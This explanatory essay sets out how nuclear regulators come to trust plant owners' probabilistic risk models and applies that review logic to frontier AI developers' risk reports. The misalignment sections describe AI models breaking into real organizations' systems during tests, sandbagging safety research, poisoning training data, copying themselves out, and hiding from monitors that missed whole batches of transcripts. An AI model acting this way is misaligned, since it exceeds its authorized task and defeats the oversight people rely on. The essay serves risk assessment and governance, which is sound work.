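# Applying nuclear risk-model review to frontier AI developers' risk estimates

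## How a nuclear plant's own risk model comes to be trusted

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways an accident can start and unfold in a complex system and estimating the frequency and consequences of each sequence. In the United States, nuclear plant owners build PRAs of their own plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, uses the results in decisions about those plants, such as how long a plant may keep running while a backup generator is out for repair.

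Each estimate comes from a risk model, a structured set of scenarios, probabilities and harms. The plant's owner builds this model, knows the plant better than the regulator does, and usually gains when the estimate is low. The NRC still relies on these models because of four checks: a consensus standard, peer review, the agency's own independent models, and rules for keeping each owner's model current. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now estimate the risks of their own products, which puts them in much the same position as plant owners. How much the nuclear checks could help with AI estimates depends on what each check does and what it needs to work.

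### From a power cut to core damage

Severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. According to NRC slides, designs and operating practices also keep changing, so the few accidents on record are weak evidence about any one plant today. Analysts instead break an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure, or at least to judge, and then combine the estimates.

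Analysts use two kinds of diagram. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a June 1985 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains both for outsiders. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, which begins an accident sequence. It then branches at each safety system, which may work or fail. Every path finishes at an end state, an outcome that the analyst counts and does not trace further.

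A hypothetical plant loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. Each time, its backup power fails with probability 0.001. If the backup fails, the crew has a few hours to restore power, and fails to do so in time with probability 0.1. These numbers are illustrative.

| Backup power works? | Power back in time? | End state | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
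| Yes | Not needed | Safe | 0.02997 |
| No | Yes | Safe | 0.000027 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.000003 |

The last row is 0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 3 in a million per year. Each probability in the chain is conditional on the events before it. If a storm brought down the power lines, it will also slow the repair crews, so a 0.1 estimated from repairs in calm weather will be too low.

Analysts derive the 0.001 from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure of a system to the failures of parts that could cause it. Suppose, again for illustration, that the plant has two diesel generators and needs only one. Each fails on its own once in 100 tries, so both fail by coincidence once in 10,000. A shared cause, such as a maintenance crew making the same mistake on both machines, disables both with probability 0.0009. The total is 0.001, and nine tenths of it comes from the shared cause. An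 analyst who left out the shared cause would report a final figure of 3 in ten million instead of 3 in a million, and readers could not detect the omission from that figure alone.

A real PRA has many initiating events, each with its own tree. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage, and the sum is the core damage frequency, the usual headline figure for a reactor. *Failing the Grade*, a critique by Lochbaum (2000) for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that a value of 5 in 100,000 means one such accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Core damage does not by itself harm the public. A Level 1 PRA stops there, a Level 2 PRA also covers the failure of the containment building and the release of radiation, and a Level 3 PRA estimates the deaths, illness and economic loss outside the plant. Lochbaum complained that most owners had submitted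 only the first two levels, which are not estimates of risk because they give the odds of an accident without its consequences.

### A discredited number and a useful method

The first full-scale PRA of nuclear plants was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its document number, WASH-1400. Before it, regulators asked designers to show that a plant would survive a set of "credible" accidents, and relied on engineering judgment that anything worse was too unlikely to matter. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974, began the study in 1972. According to an NRC history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine of the commission's staff led more than 50 people, who spent about three years studying two reactors.

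The study had a promotional purpose from the start. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, wrote in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. James Ramey, one of the commissioners, said in 1973, "If it just shows one human life [lost], I'm against [publishing] it," according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which takes the remark from Wellock's book on the subject. The finished study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with air crashes, earthquakes and other disasters in a way that favored the reactors. The NRC's press release put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a given person living near a plant at one in five billion per year.

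Critics attacked the study's numbers. After Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings over the summary, the agency appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, who reported in September 1978. They approved of the method and called event trees and fault trees the best available tool, given adequate data. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were confident that the study's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also found that the team had ignored or evaded some cogent comments from outsiders, and that the text was so unclear that many reviewers could not trace the reasoning.

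The NRC accepted all this. On January 18, 1979, its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, called the study's peer review inadequate, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But in the same statement the commission supported wider use of PRA in regulation and told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had good data behind them. NRC staff also surveyed how far licensing had come to depend on WASH-1400, and found many mentions but only three uses that needed a second look. Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer and not the physicist of the same name, sent the survey to the parties in a licensing case. The correspondence was worse, because most of it gave the study's results without proper warning of how uncertain they were.

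Ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water drained away, and operators who had misread their instruments shut off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as an important route to a meltdown, at a time when most safety work concerned large pipe breaks. But they had not foreseen the actual sequence. Bartel points out that their analysis contained no path in which operators turned the pumps off, and that the comparable reactor they had studied was of a different make. Still, two official inquiries into the accident recommended that the NRC use PRA more. The method regained credibility because of its list of what could go wrong, but its estimate of the overall risk, which was what its sponsors had mainly wanted, never recovered in the same way.

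### The owner's number

In the early 1980s plant owners began commissioning their own PRAs and used them to find defects in their plants. One company learned from its analysis that the failure of either of two relays would disable an emergency power system, reported this to the NRC and quickly fixed it. A regulator's analyst, with less access to the plant and less time, would probably not find many faults of that kind.

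But owners also had other reasons. GAO reports that Commonwealth Edison commissioned a PRA of its Zion reactors near Chicago to support requests for relief from certain regulatory requirements. According to an NRC account, the aim was to describe the risk to the large population nearby; both may be true. An owner who can show low risk can ask for fewer tests or longer repair times, which save money. The owner, who knows the plant best, therefore also has a financial stake in the estimate.

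At first, the NRC reviewed each study from top to bottom. By January 1984 it had reviewed four full-scope PRAs from industry. Each review cost $200,000 to $600,000 and took from 9 to more than 18 months. Every company had chosen its own methods, data and format, so reviewers had to start afresh each time. An NRC official told GAO that the agency faced "custom-made PRAs" as well as "custom-built plants". Between 1981 and 1983 the agency received more studies than its staff could review, and it postponed work on Zion to deal with the Indian Point plants near New York City.

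Then the volume grew. In 1988 the NRC required every owner to examine its plant for vulnerability to severe accidents, and all of them chose to do so by PRA. The agency set no minimum standard for the calculations, and Lochbaum showed what followed by comparing plants of the same design:

- Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were twins, yet on paper some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway.
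- Indian Point 3 came out more than 25 percent more likely to have an accident than Indian Point 2 next door, which had a different owner.
- Watts Bar in Tennessee at first looked about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, its sister plant. After some recalculation the ratio was two.

Lochbaum wrote as a critic of the industry, and sister plants can have real differences in equipment, site and crew. Those differences may well explain the 25 percent gap, but they don't explain well a factor of 13 that falls to 2 on recalculation. The Tennessee case is the most instructive of the three because one company owned both plants and had no obvious reason to make its newer one look worse. Different assumptions are enough to make a comparison unreliable, even when everyone acts in good faith. When a company also benefits from a low estimate, the regulator cannot tell from the result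 alone whether the model is careful or merely convenient.

Meanwhile, the NRC was approving cuts in tests and inspections based partly on these figures. On one day in October 2000, according to the NRC transcript, the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had on its agenda both Lochbaum's critique and two remedies already in draft: the industry's guidelines for peer review of PRAs and a proposed national standard for PRAs.

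### The logic of Regulatory Guide 1.200

The NRC brought these pieces together in 2004 in Regulatory Guide 1.200. The guide's third revision, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), describes the arrangement in its opening paragraph. If an owner has built its risk model to an NRC-endorsed standard, and outside analysts have reviewed it through an NRC-endorsed process, NRC staff need not examine the whole model in depth. They can focus on the key assumptions and the areas of concern identified by the peer reviewers, where these are relevant to the decision at hand.

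An owner that wants, say, a longer repair time for a generator first builds its risk model to the standard. Qualified reviewers compare the model with the standard and record its strengths and weaknesses, including findings, which are defects the owner has to resolve. The owner resolves the findings, or explains why an open one does not affect the request, and files the application. The NRC's reviewer then starts from a short list of places where the model might be wrong, instead of a custom-made study of unknown quality.

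The industry plays a large part in this. Two engineering societies publish the standard, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the guidance on peer review. The NRC keeps control by publishing its own positions on what a sound PRA contains, comparing the industry's documents with them, and listing exceptions where it disagrees. The standard, the peer review and the NRC's positions would each lose much of their value if any one were missing. Without peer review, each owner would be judging its own work. Reviewers without a standard would have only their own opinions to go by, as the NRC's reviewers did in 1983. If the NRC had no positions of its own, the industry would decide how good a PRA has to be.

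The guide is voluntary, and an owner may justify its model in some other way, though the review would presumably take longer. The NRC also reserves the right to look deeper when a request is unusual, when the methods are new, or when the plant exists only as a design. Reactors are a mature technology with thousands of reactor-years of operation, so this exception is modest for them. But nearly all of AI developers' methods are new, so a similar exception could apply to almost every review of their models.

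Three of the four checks have a place in the guide, and the NRC's own models stand outside it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish the consensus standard. It sets out what a risk model must contain, from the search for initiating events to the treatment of human error, and defines capability categories that grade the work by its detail and realism. Two owners who follow the standard can still get different numbers for twin plants, but a reader is more likely to find out why.

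Peer reviewers are qualified analysts who did not build the model, many of them from other companies. They know from their own plants where such models tend to go wrong. Their findings give the NRC a list of weak points that would take its small staff months to compile.

The NRC's reference models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk models, let its staff estimate a plant's risk without using the owner's figures. The models cost money to maintain, and in 2016 the staff considered alternatives, including using owners' models instead, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process*.

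Configuration control procedures keep a risk model matched to the current plant. Lochbaum found that the publicly available studies, which owners had submitted in the early 1990s, did not account for later changes to the plants. Federal rules now require holders of one newer type of license to upgrade their probabilistic risk assessments every four years.

### Adequate for what?

The regulator must decide whether a risk model is good enough for the particular decision it is meant to support, and none of these checks shows that a model is good in general. NRC staff used to call this "technical adequacy" or "quality" and now prefer "acceptability", which they treat as the same idea. The underlying model must always meet the NRC's positions, but the version an owner uses for a request needs only the scope and detail that the request calls for. The agency's overview page, NRC's *Risk-Informed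 Activities Technical Guidance Program*, gives two examples. A request to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer may need only part of the model, while a scheme that sorts all of a plant's equipment by its importance to safety may need the whole model.

To apply the first example to the illustrative plant, suppose one of its two generators is dismantled for repair. Backup power then fails about once in 100 demands instead of once in 1,000, so the core damage frequency from a power cut rises about tenfold, to roughly 3 in 100,000 per year, until the repair is finished. A two-week repair adds about one in a million to the chance of core damage that year. The NRC has numerical guidelines for judging whether that increase is small enough. The estimate's credibility depends on a few inputs: how often the outside supply fails, how reliable the remaining generator is, and how fast crews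 restore power. A crude treatment of pipe breaks elsewhere in the model would hardly affect this estimate, but the owner could not then rely on the model to show that the plant's pipes need fewer inspections.

If the model lacks a part that the decision needs, such as the risk from earthquakes, the owner can either show with a deliberately pessimistic calculation that the missing part could not change the answer, or narrow its request.

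Adequacy also depends on whether a decision needs an absolute number or only a comparison. The NRC made this distinction in January 1979, in the instructions to staff that Hendrie enclosed with the policy statement. Staff could use PRA to judge which accident sequences mattered more than others, provided the cases were similar enough, but they were not to make WASH-1400's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision. Six years later, GAO illustrated why. Two plants had the same estimated frequency of core melt, 1 in 2,500 per year, and the NRC's proposed safety goal was 1 in 10,000. NRC staff put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten either way, so the true figure for each plant could lie anywhere between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000. Nobody could say whether either plant met the goal or which was safer. Most of the experts GAO consulted still thought that PRA could rank the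 systems within a plant by their contribution to risk, which is enough for an owner deciding which pump to replace first.

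## What frontier AI developers now present as risk estimates

A reviewer would find mostly prose in a frontier AI developer's risk estimates, rather than the event trees, fault trees and core damage frequency that an NRC reviewer finds in a plant owner's risk model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) in August. The report states its main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

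Anthropic began writing such reports in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), as practice for requirements it might later set for itself in its safety framework. Most of what developers publish about risk still follows the logic of their safety frameworks.

### Thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on when an AI model needs stronger protection. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as guiding a novice through the production of a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the results reach the threshold for that ability, or come too close for the developer to rule it out, the developer applies safeguards it chose in advance, such as filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens.

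A threshold of this kind describes the AI model, but harm also depends on other factors. To estimate the harm from biological weapons, an analyst would need to know how many people would try to make one, how much the AI model improves their chances (the uplift), how often the safeguards stop them, and how many people a successful attack would kill. The tests provide evidence about the uplift but very little about the other factors. Suppose two AI models get the same score on a biology test, and that score puts both over the threshold. One developer offers its AI model to a few vetted laboratories, and the other lets anyone download it. The risk from the second is far greater. Relying on such thresholds resembles the nuclear industry's reliance on "credible" accidents before WASH-1400.

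Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This threshold measures the speed of research, not the damage it might do, so a company could reach it while the risk of catastrophe remains low. In August Anthropic judged, with reduced confidence, that it had not reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought it plausible that Anthropic had, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

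A documented safeguard also doesn't establish how much protection there is. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about them, so the added risk may have been slight. But a nuclear analyst would include the time the filters were off in the risk estimate, as they would for a generator out for repair.

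Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report begins with changes to its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the weapons threshold now covers only whether an AI model can substitute for scarce human experts, which leaves out other routes to a weapon. He expects any developer whose AI model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

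### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The August report covers three kinds of catastrophe: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its analysis of misalignment is the most formal, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how that analysis is structured. The analysis applies mainly to two AI models that existed on July 15, 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable "Model 2", which Anthropic uses only internally.

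Anthropic calls a computation inside an AI model misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, the document that describes its intended character. The computation must also be able to affect what the model does. The danger is that a model with access to an organization's systems could tamper with those systems or the organization's decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later.

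In the eight pathways, an AI model might hold back effort on safety research in general, which Anthropic calls sandbagging, or sabotage particular projects. It might hide flaws in code or poison training data for the benefit of later AI models. It might copy itself to outside computers, or run unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine research at other developers or decisions in major governments.

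The risk is the total catastrophic harm to expect from such computations after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic first separates out harm by routes not on the list of eight and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It sorts the remainder by whether there is already reason to think the misalignment exists (known or unknown), and whether it appears across a broad range of inputs or only in special circumstances (pervasive or context-dependent). For each type,

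risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated.

The ratings, as the LessWrong explainer collects them, are these:

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for chance and harm together) | See left | Low |

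Eight claims support the ratings. Claim 1 does not correspond to any cell of the table, but most of the others depend on it. In it, Anthropic argues that its AI models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would expose them. In tests, the models were poor at reasoning without leaving traces, at keeping things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. If the models can't hide bad behavior, its absence from the records is good evidence that there is little of it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts the evidence, since an AI model that was good at hiding might also recognize a test and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this claim among its own limitations and accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

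Claim 2 is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic has seen its AI models misbehave, but it attributes this to the models trying too hard to finish a task and has found no sign of hidden aims. It adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. It had not yet reviewed the records of an incident with Mythos 5 at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

For unknown pervasive misalignment, which Claim 3 rates as very unlikely, Anthropic has four lines of evidence:

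- Earlier AI models, trained in similar ways, did not show it. Anthropic concludes that it is "unlikely".
- When researchers deliberately trained AI models to be misaligned, the results were easy to spot. This makes it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic had become less confident here after events at OpenAI that ended in the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- The particular training of Mythos 5 and Model 2 gave little opportunity for it to develop unseen. Again it is "somewhat unlikely".
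- The tests of the finished AI models did not reveal it, so it is "unlikely".

Two verdicts of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" thus become "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly misaligned AI model would have a 0.3 chance of passing each of four checks. It would pass all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. But if the checks share a blind spot, an AI model that passes one will probably pass the others, and the probability of passing all four stays near 0.3. A good ability to hide would create such a blind spot, at least for the first and last items, much as the maintenance mistake disables both of a plant's generators.

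Context-dependent misalignment is harder to exclude, because the circumstances that trigger it may never arise in testing. In Claim 4, Anthropic rates the expected harm as low, but with less confidence and based on weaker versions of the same evidence. It adds that a successful attempt would require an AI model to get many things right, and that current models cannot do this. Mowshowitz finds little here beyond an appeal to experience.

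Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. Part of the argument for it resembles an event tree, with the steps that a misaligned AI model would probably make many attempts to cause harm, many of those would occur where Anthropic monitors its AI models, the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then act. This part covers reversible harm from Anthropic's internal use, and separate arguments cover sandbagging, irreversible harm and use by outside customers.

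Recent events bear on the monitoring steps. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of AI models breaking into real organizations' systems. Mowshowitz points out that the company had noticed none of them until the trouble at OpenAI prompted the search. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. In all four cases Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, so the cases are weak evidence that it was trying to escape notice. They are better evidence that a whole batch of attempts can go unmonitored. When that happens, a large number of attempts does little to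 improve the odds of catching one.

Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown must already have got past the monitoring. The chance of mitigation therefore has to be estimated for cases where monitoring has already failed. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, because Anthropic has looked for others and thinks the list covers the plausible ones. Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because an effective hidden flaw would be hard to insert and few people would have a motive.

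Anthropic concludes from this that the risk from the eight pathways is very low, then raises its rating to low because its uncertainty has grown. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Mowshowitz agrees with the result but notes that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because a sum is at least as large as its largest part and Anthropic had already rated the engineered part as low.

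### The same argument as a nuclear analyst would see it

| Element | Nuclear PRA | Anthropic's section on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | A specific occurrence, with a frequency per year | A misaligned computation, with a likelihood in words |
| Accident sequences | An event tree for each initiating event | Eight pathways, with a brief assessment of each |
| Safety systems | Fault trees that go down to pumps, relays and human errors | Descriptions of monitoring, code review and containment, with evaluations of some monitoring |
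| Shared causes | Separate terms in the fault trees | A warning that many claims depend on Claim 1 |
| End state | Core damage, a release of radiation, or deaths | A greater risk of serious harm later |
| Uncertainty | A range around the frequency | A list of limitations, and a rating one grade higher |
| Result | Core damage frequency | "Low" |

The section has the basic structure of a risk model, which many early nuclear safety documents lacked. A reviewer can see which claim supports which rating, and that Anthropic leaves one rating blank, the one for the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would do. A PRA reviewer would probably record a missing term like this as a finding.

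Expressing likelihoods in words is a bigger obstacle. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 60 percent, which puts the chance of pervasive misalignment that safeguards fail to contain at 0.004. Another might take them to mean 1 in 10,000 and 80 percent, which gives 0.00002. Both could endorse Anthropic's conclusion even though their estimates differ by a factor of 200. Words also make it difficult to rank the pathways by how much each contributes to the total, which is the use of PRA that most of GAO's experts trusted.

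The end state is also less definite than core damage. Engineers can define core damage physically and agree on whether it has happened. An AI model that corrupts a safety study has not yet hurt anyone, and any harm depends on what later AI models do and whether people discover the problem in time.

The grades are too coarse to track changes over time. Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) called it "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the grade stayed the same although the estimated risk had risen. In June the system card for Mythos 5, the document that accompanied the model's release, said the risk "remains" low. Anthropic's changelog (2026) records that the company corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match a later section. The August report then raised the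 rating to "low". With a PRA, a reader who suspected an error like the one in June could check the total by adding up the figures for each accident sequence.

### Other developers, other formats

The August report takes a different form from its predecessor. The corresponding section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was about "sabotage" and began with a claim about prior expectations, followed by one about alignment tests. To find out what changed in six months, a reviewer has to match the two arguments by hand.

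The differences between companies are larger. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical", and calls for one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards are sufficient. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company stated for each area of risk whether the model had reached the relevant level. Both formats show whether a model has reached a threshold, but neither calls for a sum of expected harms like Anthropic's. The nuclear PRAs of the early 1980s were also custom-made, but they all produced frequencies. Some common ground must exist between the companies, because METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report*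 (2026).

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier AI model, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This end state is clearer than Anthropic's, but the law does not require developers to estimate the probability of reaching it.

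New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law. Both laws now define large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes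 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state could therefore become more specific about assessments without a new law.

The European Union asks the most of developers. Its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers start a year later, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to model each systemic risk, building on scenarios they have already developed (Measure 3.3), and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).

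Both measures call for methods that are at least "state of the art", but neither names a method that would qualify. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word, and one of the code's examples is a score of "moderate", so the form of Anthropic's "low" is acceptable. If the Commission's staff thought the reasoning behind such an estimate was poor, they would have no agreed technical standard to prove it.

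## Deciding what the risk model must cover

Under the European code, developers must model each systemic risk, but they decide where a risk model starts and stops. Before estimating anything, a nuclear analyst settles this by defining the initiating events, the end states and the system boundary, which separates what the analyst models from what the analyst takes as given. Mistakes at this stage are harder to spot than a poor probability, because a reviewer can see a value of 0.1 and argue for 0.3, but an initiating event that nobody thought of does not appear in the model.

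### How nuclear analysts look for initiating events

The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance, *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), defines an initiating event as one that disturbs normal operation and either damages the reactor core directly or will do so unless equipment or operators respond successfully. It recommends combining several ways of finding these events. Analysts read the plant's existing safety analysis, study the operating history of the plant and similar plants, and compare their list of events with those in other plants' risk models. They also go through the equipment item by item, asking how each part could fail, and work backwards from a disturbance of normal operation to the failures that could cause it.

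No test can prove the list complete, but the IAEA says that a broad enough combination of searches gives confidence that it is as complete as possible. The list should include partial failures as well as total ones, events in every permitted operating state (such as running with one coolant loop out of service), and very rare events with severe consequences. New designs have little or no operating history, so analysts have to examine every system for failures peculiar to that design. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* provides guidance for reactors of any technology.

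Physics limits the search for initiating events, because most of them matter because they threaten one of a few safety functions: removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the system, keeping the coolant circuit intact, and controlling the nuclear reaction. A risk model with an event tree for loss of cooling water already largely covers jellyfish clogging a plant's seawater intake, even if the analyst never thought of them. The jellyfish make loss of cooling water somewhat more frequent, but much the same safety systems have to respond. The model can still omit something later in the accident sequence, such as the pump shutdown missing from Rasmussen's study.

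### What could start an accident with an AI model

The most familiar candidate for an initiating event is a misuse attempt, in which a person tries to use an AI model to do harm. Like a power cut at a nuclear plant, it happens fairly often and usually causes no harm. The event tree would branch at each obstacle: the AI model's refusal, the developer's filters, the closing of the account, and any defenses the intended victim has. Developers can count these attempts from their own records, but only the ones they notice.

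Theft of an AI model's weights is much rarer. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the AI model without the developer. A theft therefore starts its own sequence and removes the filters and account checks from every later misuse attempt by the thief. Nuclear analysts treat earthquakes similarly, because one earthquake can both cut off outside power and break the backup generators. If a developer's risk model listed theft but still assumed that filters were fully effective in the misuse sequences that follow, its estimate would be too low.

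An AI agent, meaning an AI model that carries out long tasks by using software tools, can also act outside its task without anyone intending harm, as Claude did when it broke into four real organizations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's own analysis of misalignment starts earlier, with a misaligned computation, which nobody can observe directly. An unauthorized action is an easier initiating event to define and count, and it covers the four break-ins whatever Claude's motives were. However, an AI model that sandbags, or quietly holds back effort, on safety research takes no unauthorized action, so a risk model would need a separate initiating event for sandbagging.

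The IAEA's advice about operating states also applies to AI developers. A developer that lists misuse attempts only for its public product will miss attempts made through test environments, internal tools and arrangements like the one under which Anthropic's contractors worked with the bioweapon filters off.

### Where to draw the boundary

| Boundary | What the risk model represents | What it takes as given |
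|---|---|---|
| The AI model alone | What it can do in tests | Tools, safeguards, users and victims |
| The AI model with its tools | Also its software tools, filters and account controls | The number of attackers and the strength of victims' defenses |
| The developer's internal use | Agents at work inside the company, staff oversight and the security of the weights | What happens outside the company |
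| Society's defenses | Also attackers, victims, backups, police and hospitals | Slow changes, such as the growth of the economy |

Tests are best suited to the narrowest boundary, the AI model alone, which is probably why so much published evidence covers only that. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) classes an AI model's capabilities as hazards, meaning sources of risk, and finds that published scenarios usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, treats the AI model together with its tools and interfaces as the thing to assess. That seems the sensible minimum, because an AI model that can run code on a company's servers poses very different risks from one that can only write text, even if the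 two have the same weights.

Internal use needs its own analysis because some AI models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, never reach the public. Outsiders cannot misuse Model 2 through a public product, but they can steal it, and it can act outside its tasks while the company is using it. A risk model that covered only publicly released AI models would leave it out.

Any estimate of actual harm has to account for society's defenses, although developers know less about these than about their own products. An analyst can include a defense as a fixed assumption, for instance that small firms keep backups as well as they do today. The documentation should state the assumption and its date. The IAEA recommends that owners consider a "freeze date", the day on which the plant was as the risk model describes it. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a record of the AI model's version, tools and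 safeguards, and of the assumed state of the outside world.

Attackers can use several companies' AI models in one attack, so a risk model that covers only one developer's products can also leave out part of the attack. Nuclear analysts have a milder form of this problem at sites with more than one reactor. They consider how the other reactors could help or hinder the one under study, and use a separate multi-unit analysis for the whole site.

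### What to count, and per what

Deaths and financial losses are the obvious end states, since people care about them directly and California's law uses both. But they are the furthest from anything a developer can observe, and there is no natural way to add them together. Nuclear analysts often stop earlier, at core damage, because engineers can define it and because it usually comes before a serious release of radiation from a reactor. A useful intermediate end state for AI would also need to be definable and to come before most serious harms.

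For weight theft, the end state would probably be a complete copy of the weights outside the developer's control. For biological weapons, it could be the possession of a working agent by someone who intends to use it. For an AI agent, it could be a running copy of the model that its developer cannot shut down. These end states are more definite than Anthropic's "greater risk of serious harm later", and they leave the final damage to a separate calculation. Lochbaum's objection to Level 1 studies, that the frequency of an intermediate state is not by itself an estimate of risk, would also apply here. It may be best to report both the frequency and the estimated damage, so that a reviewer can accept the frequency while disputing the number of deaths.

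The choice of unit can make the same risk look large or small. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The AI equivalent would be a figure per deployment or per task. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious incident in each task, and customers give it ten million tasks a year, the developer should expect ten serious incidents a year. A figure per task helps a customer decide whether to delegate a job, but the public also needs to know the number of tasks.

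Risk estimates per year suit regulators, who can compare them with other dangers, while estimates per AI model suit decisions about a release. For estimates per model, the period they cover needs careful choice, because a company may withdraw a model after a few months while a stolen copy stays in use. Regulators also can't simply add up the estimates for different AI models. Frequencies for different reactors add fairly well because each reactor can melt down separately. But if the same 300 criminals use three companies' AI models, each company may count all 300, and the sum would count them three times.

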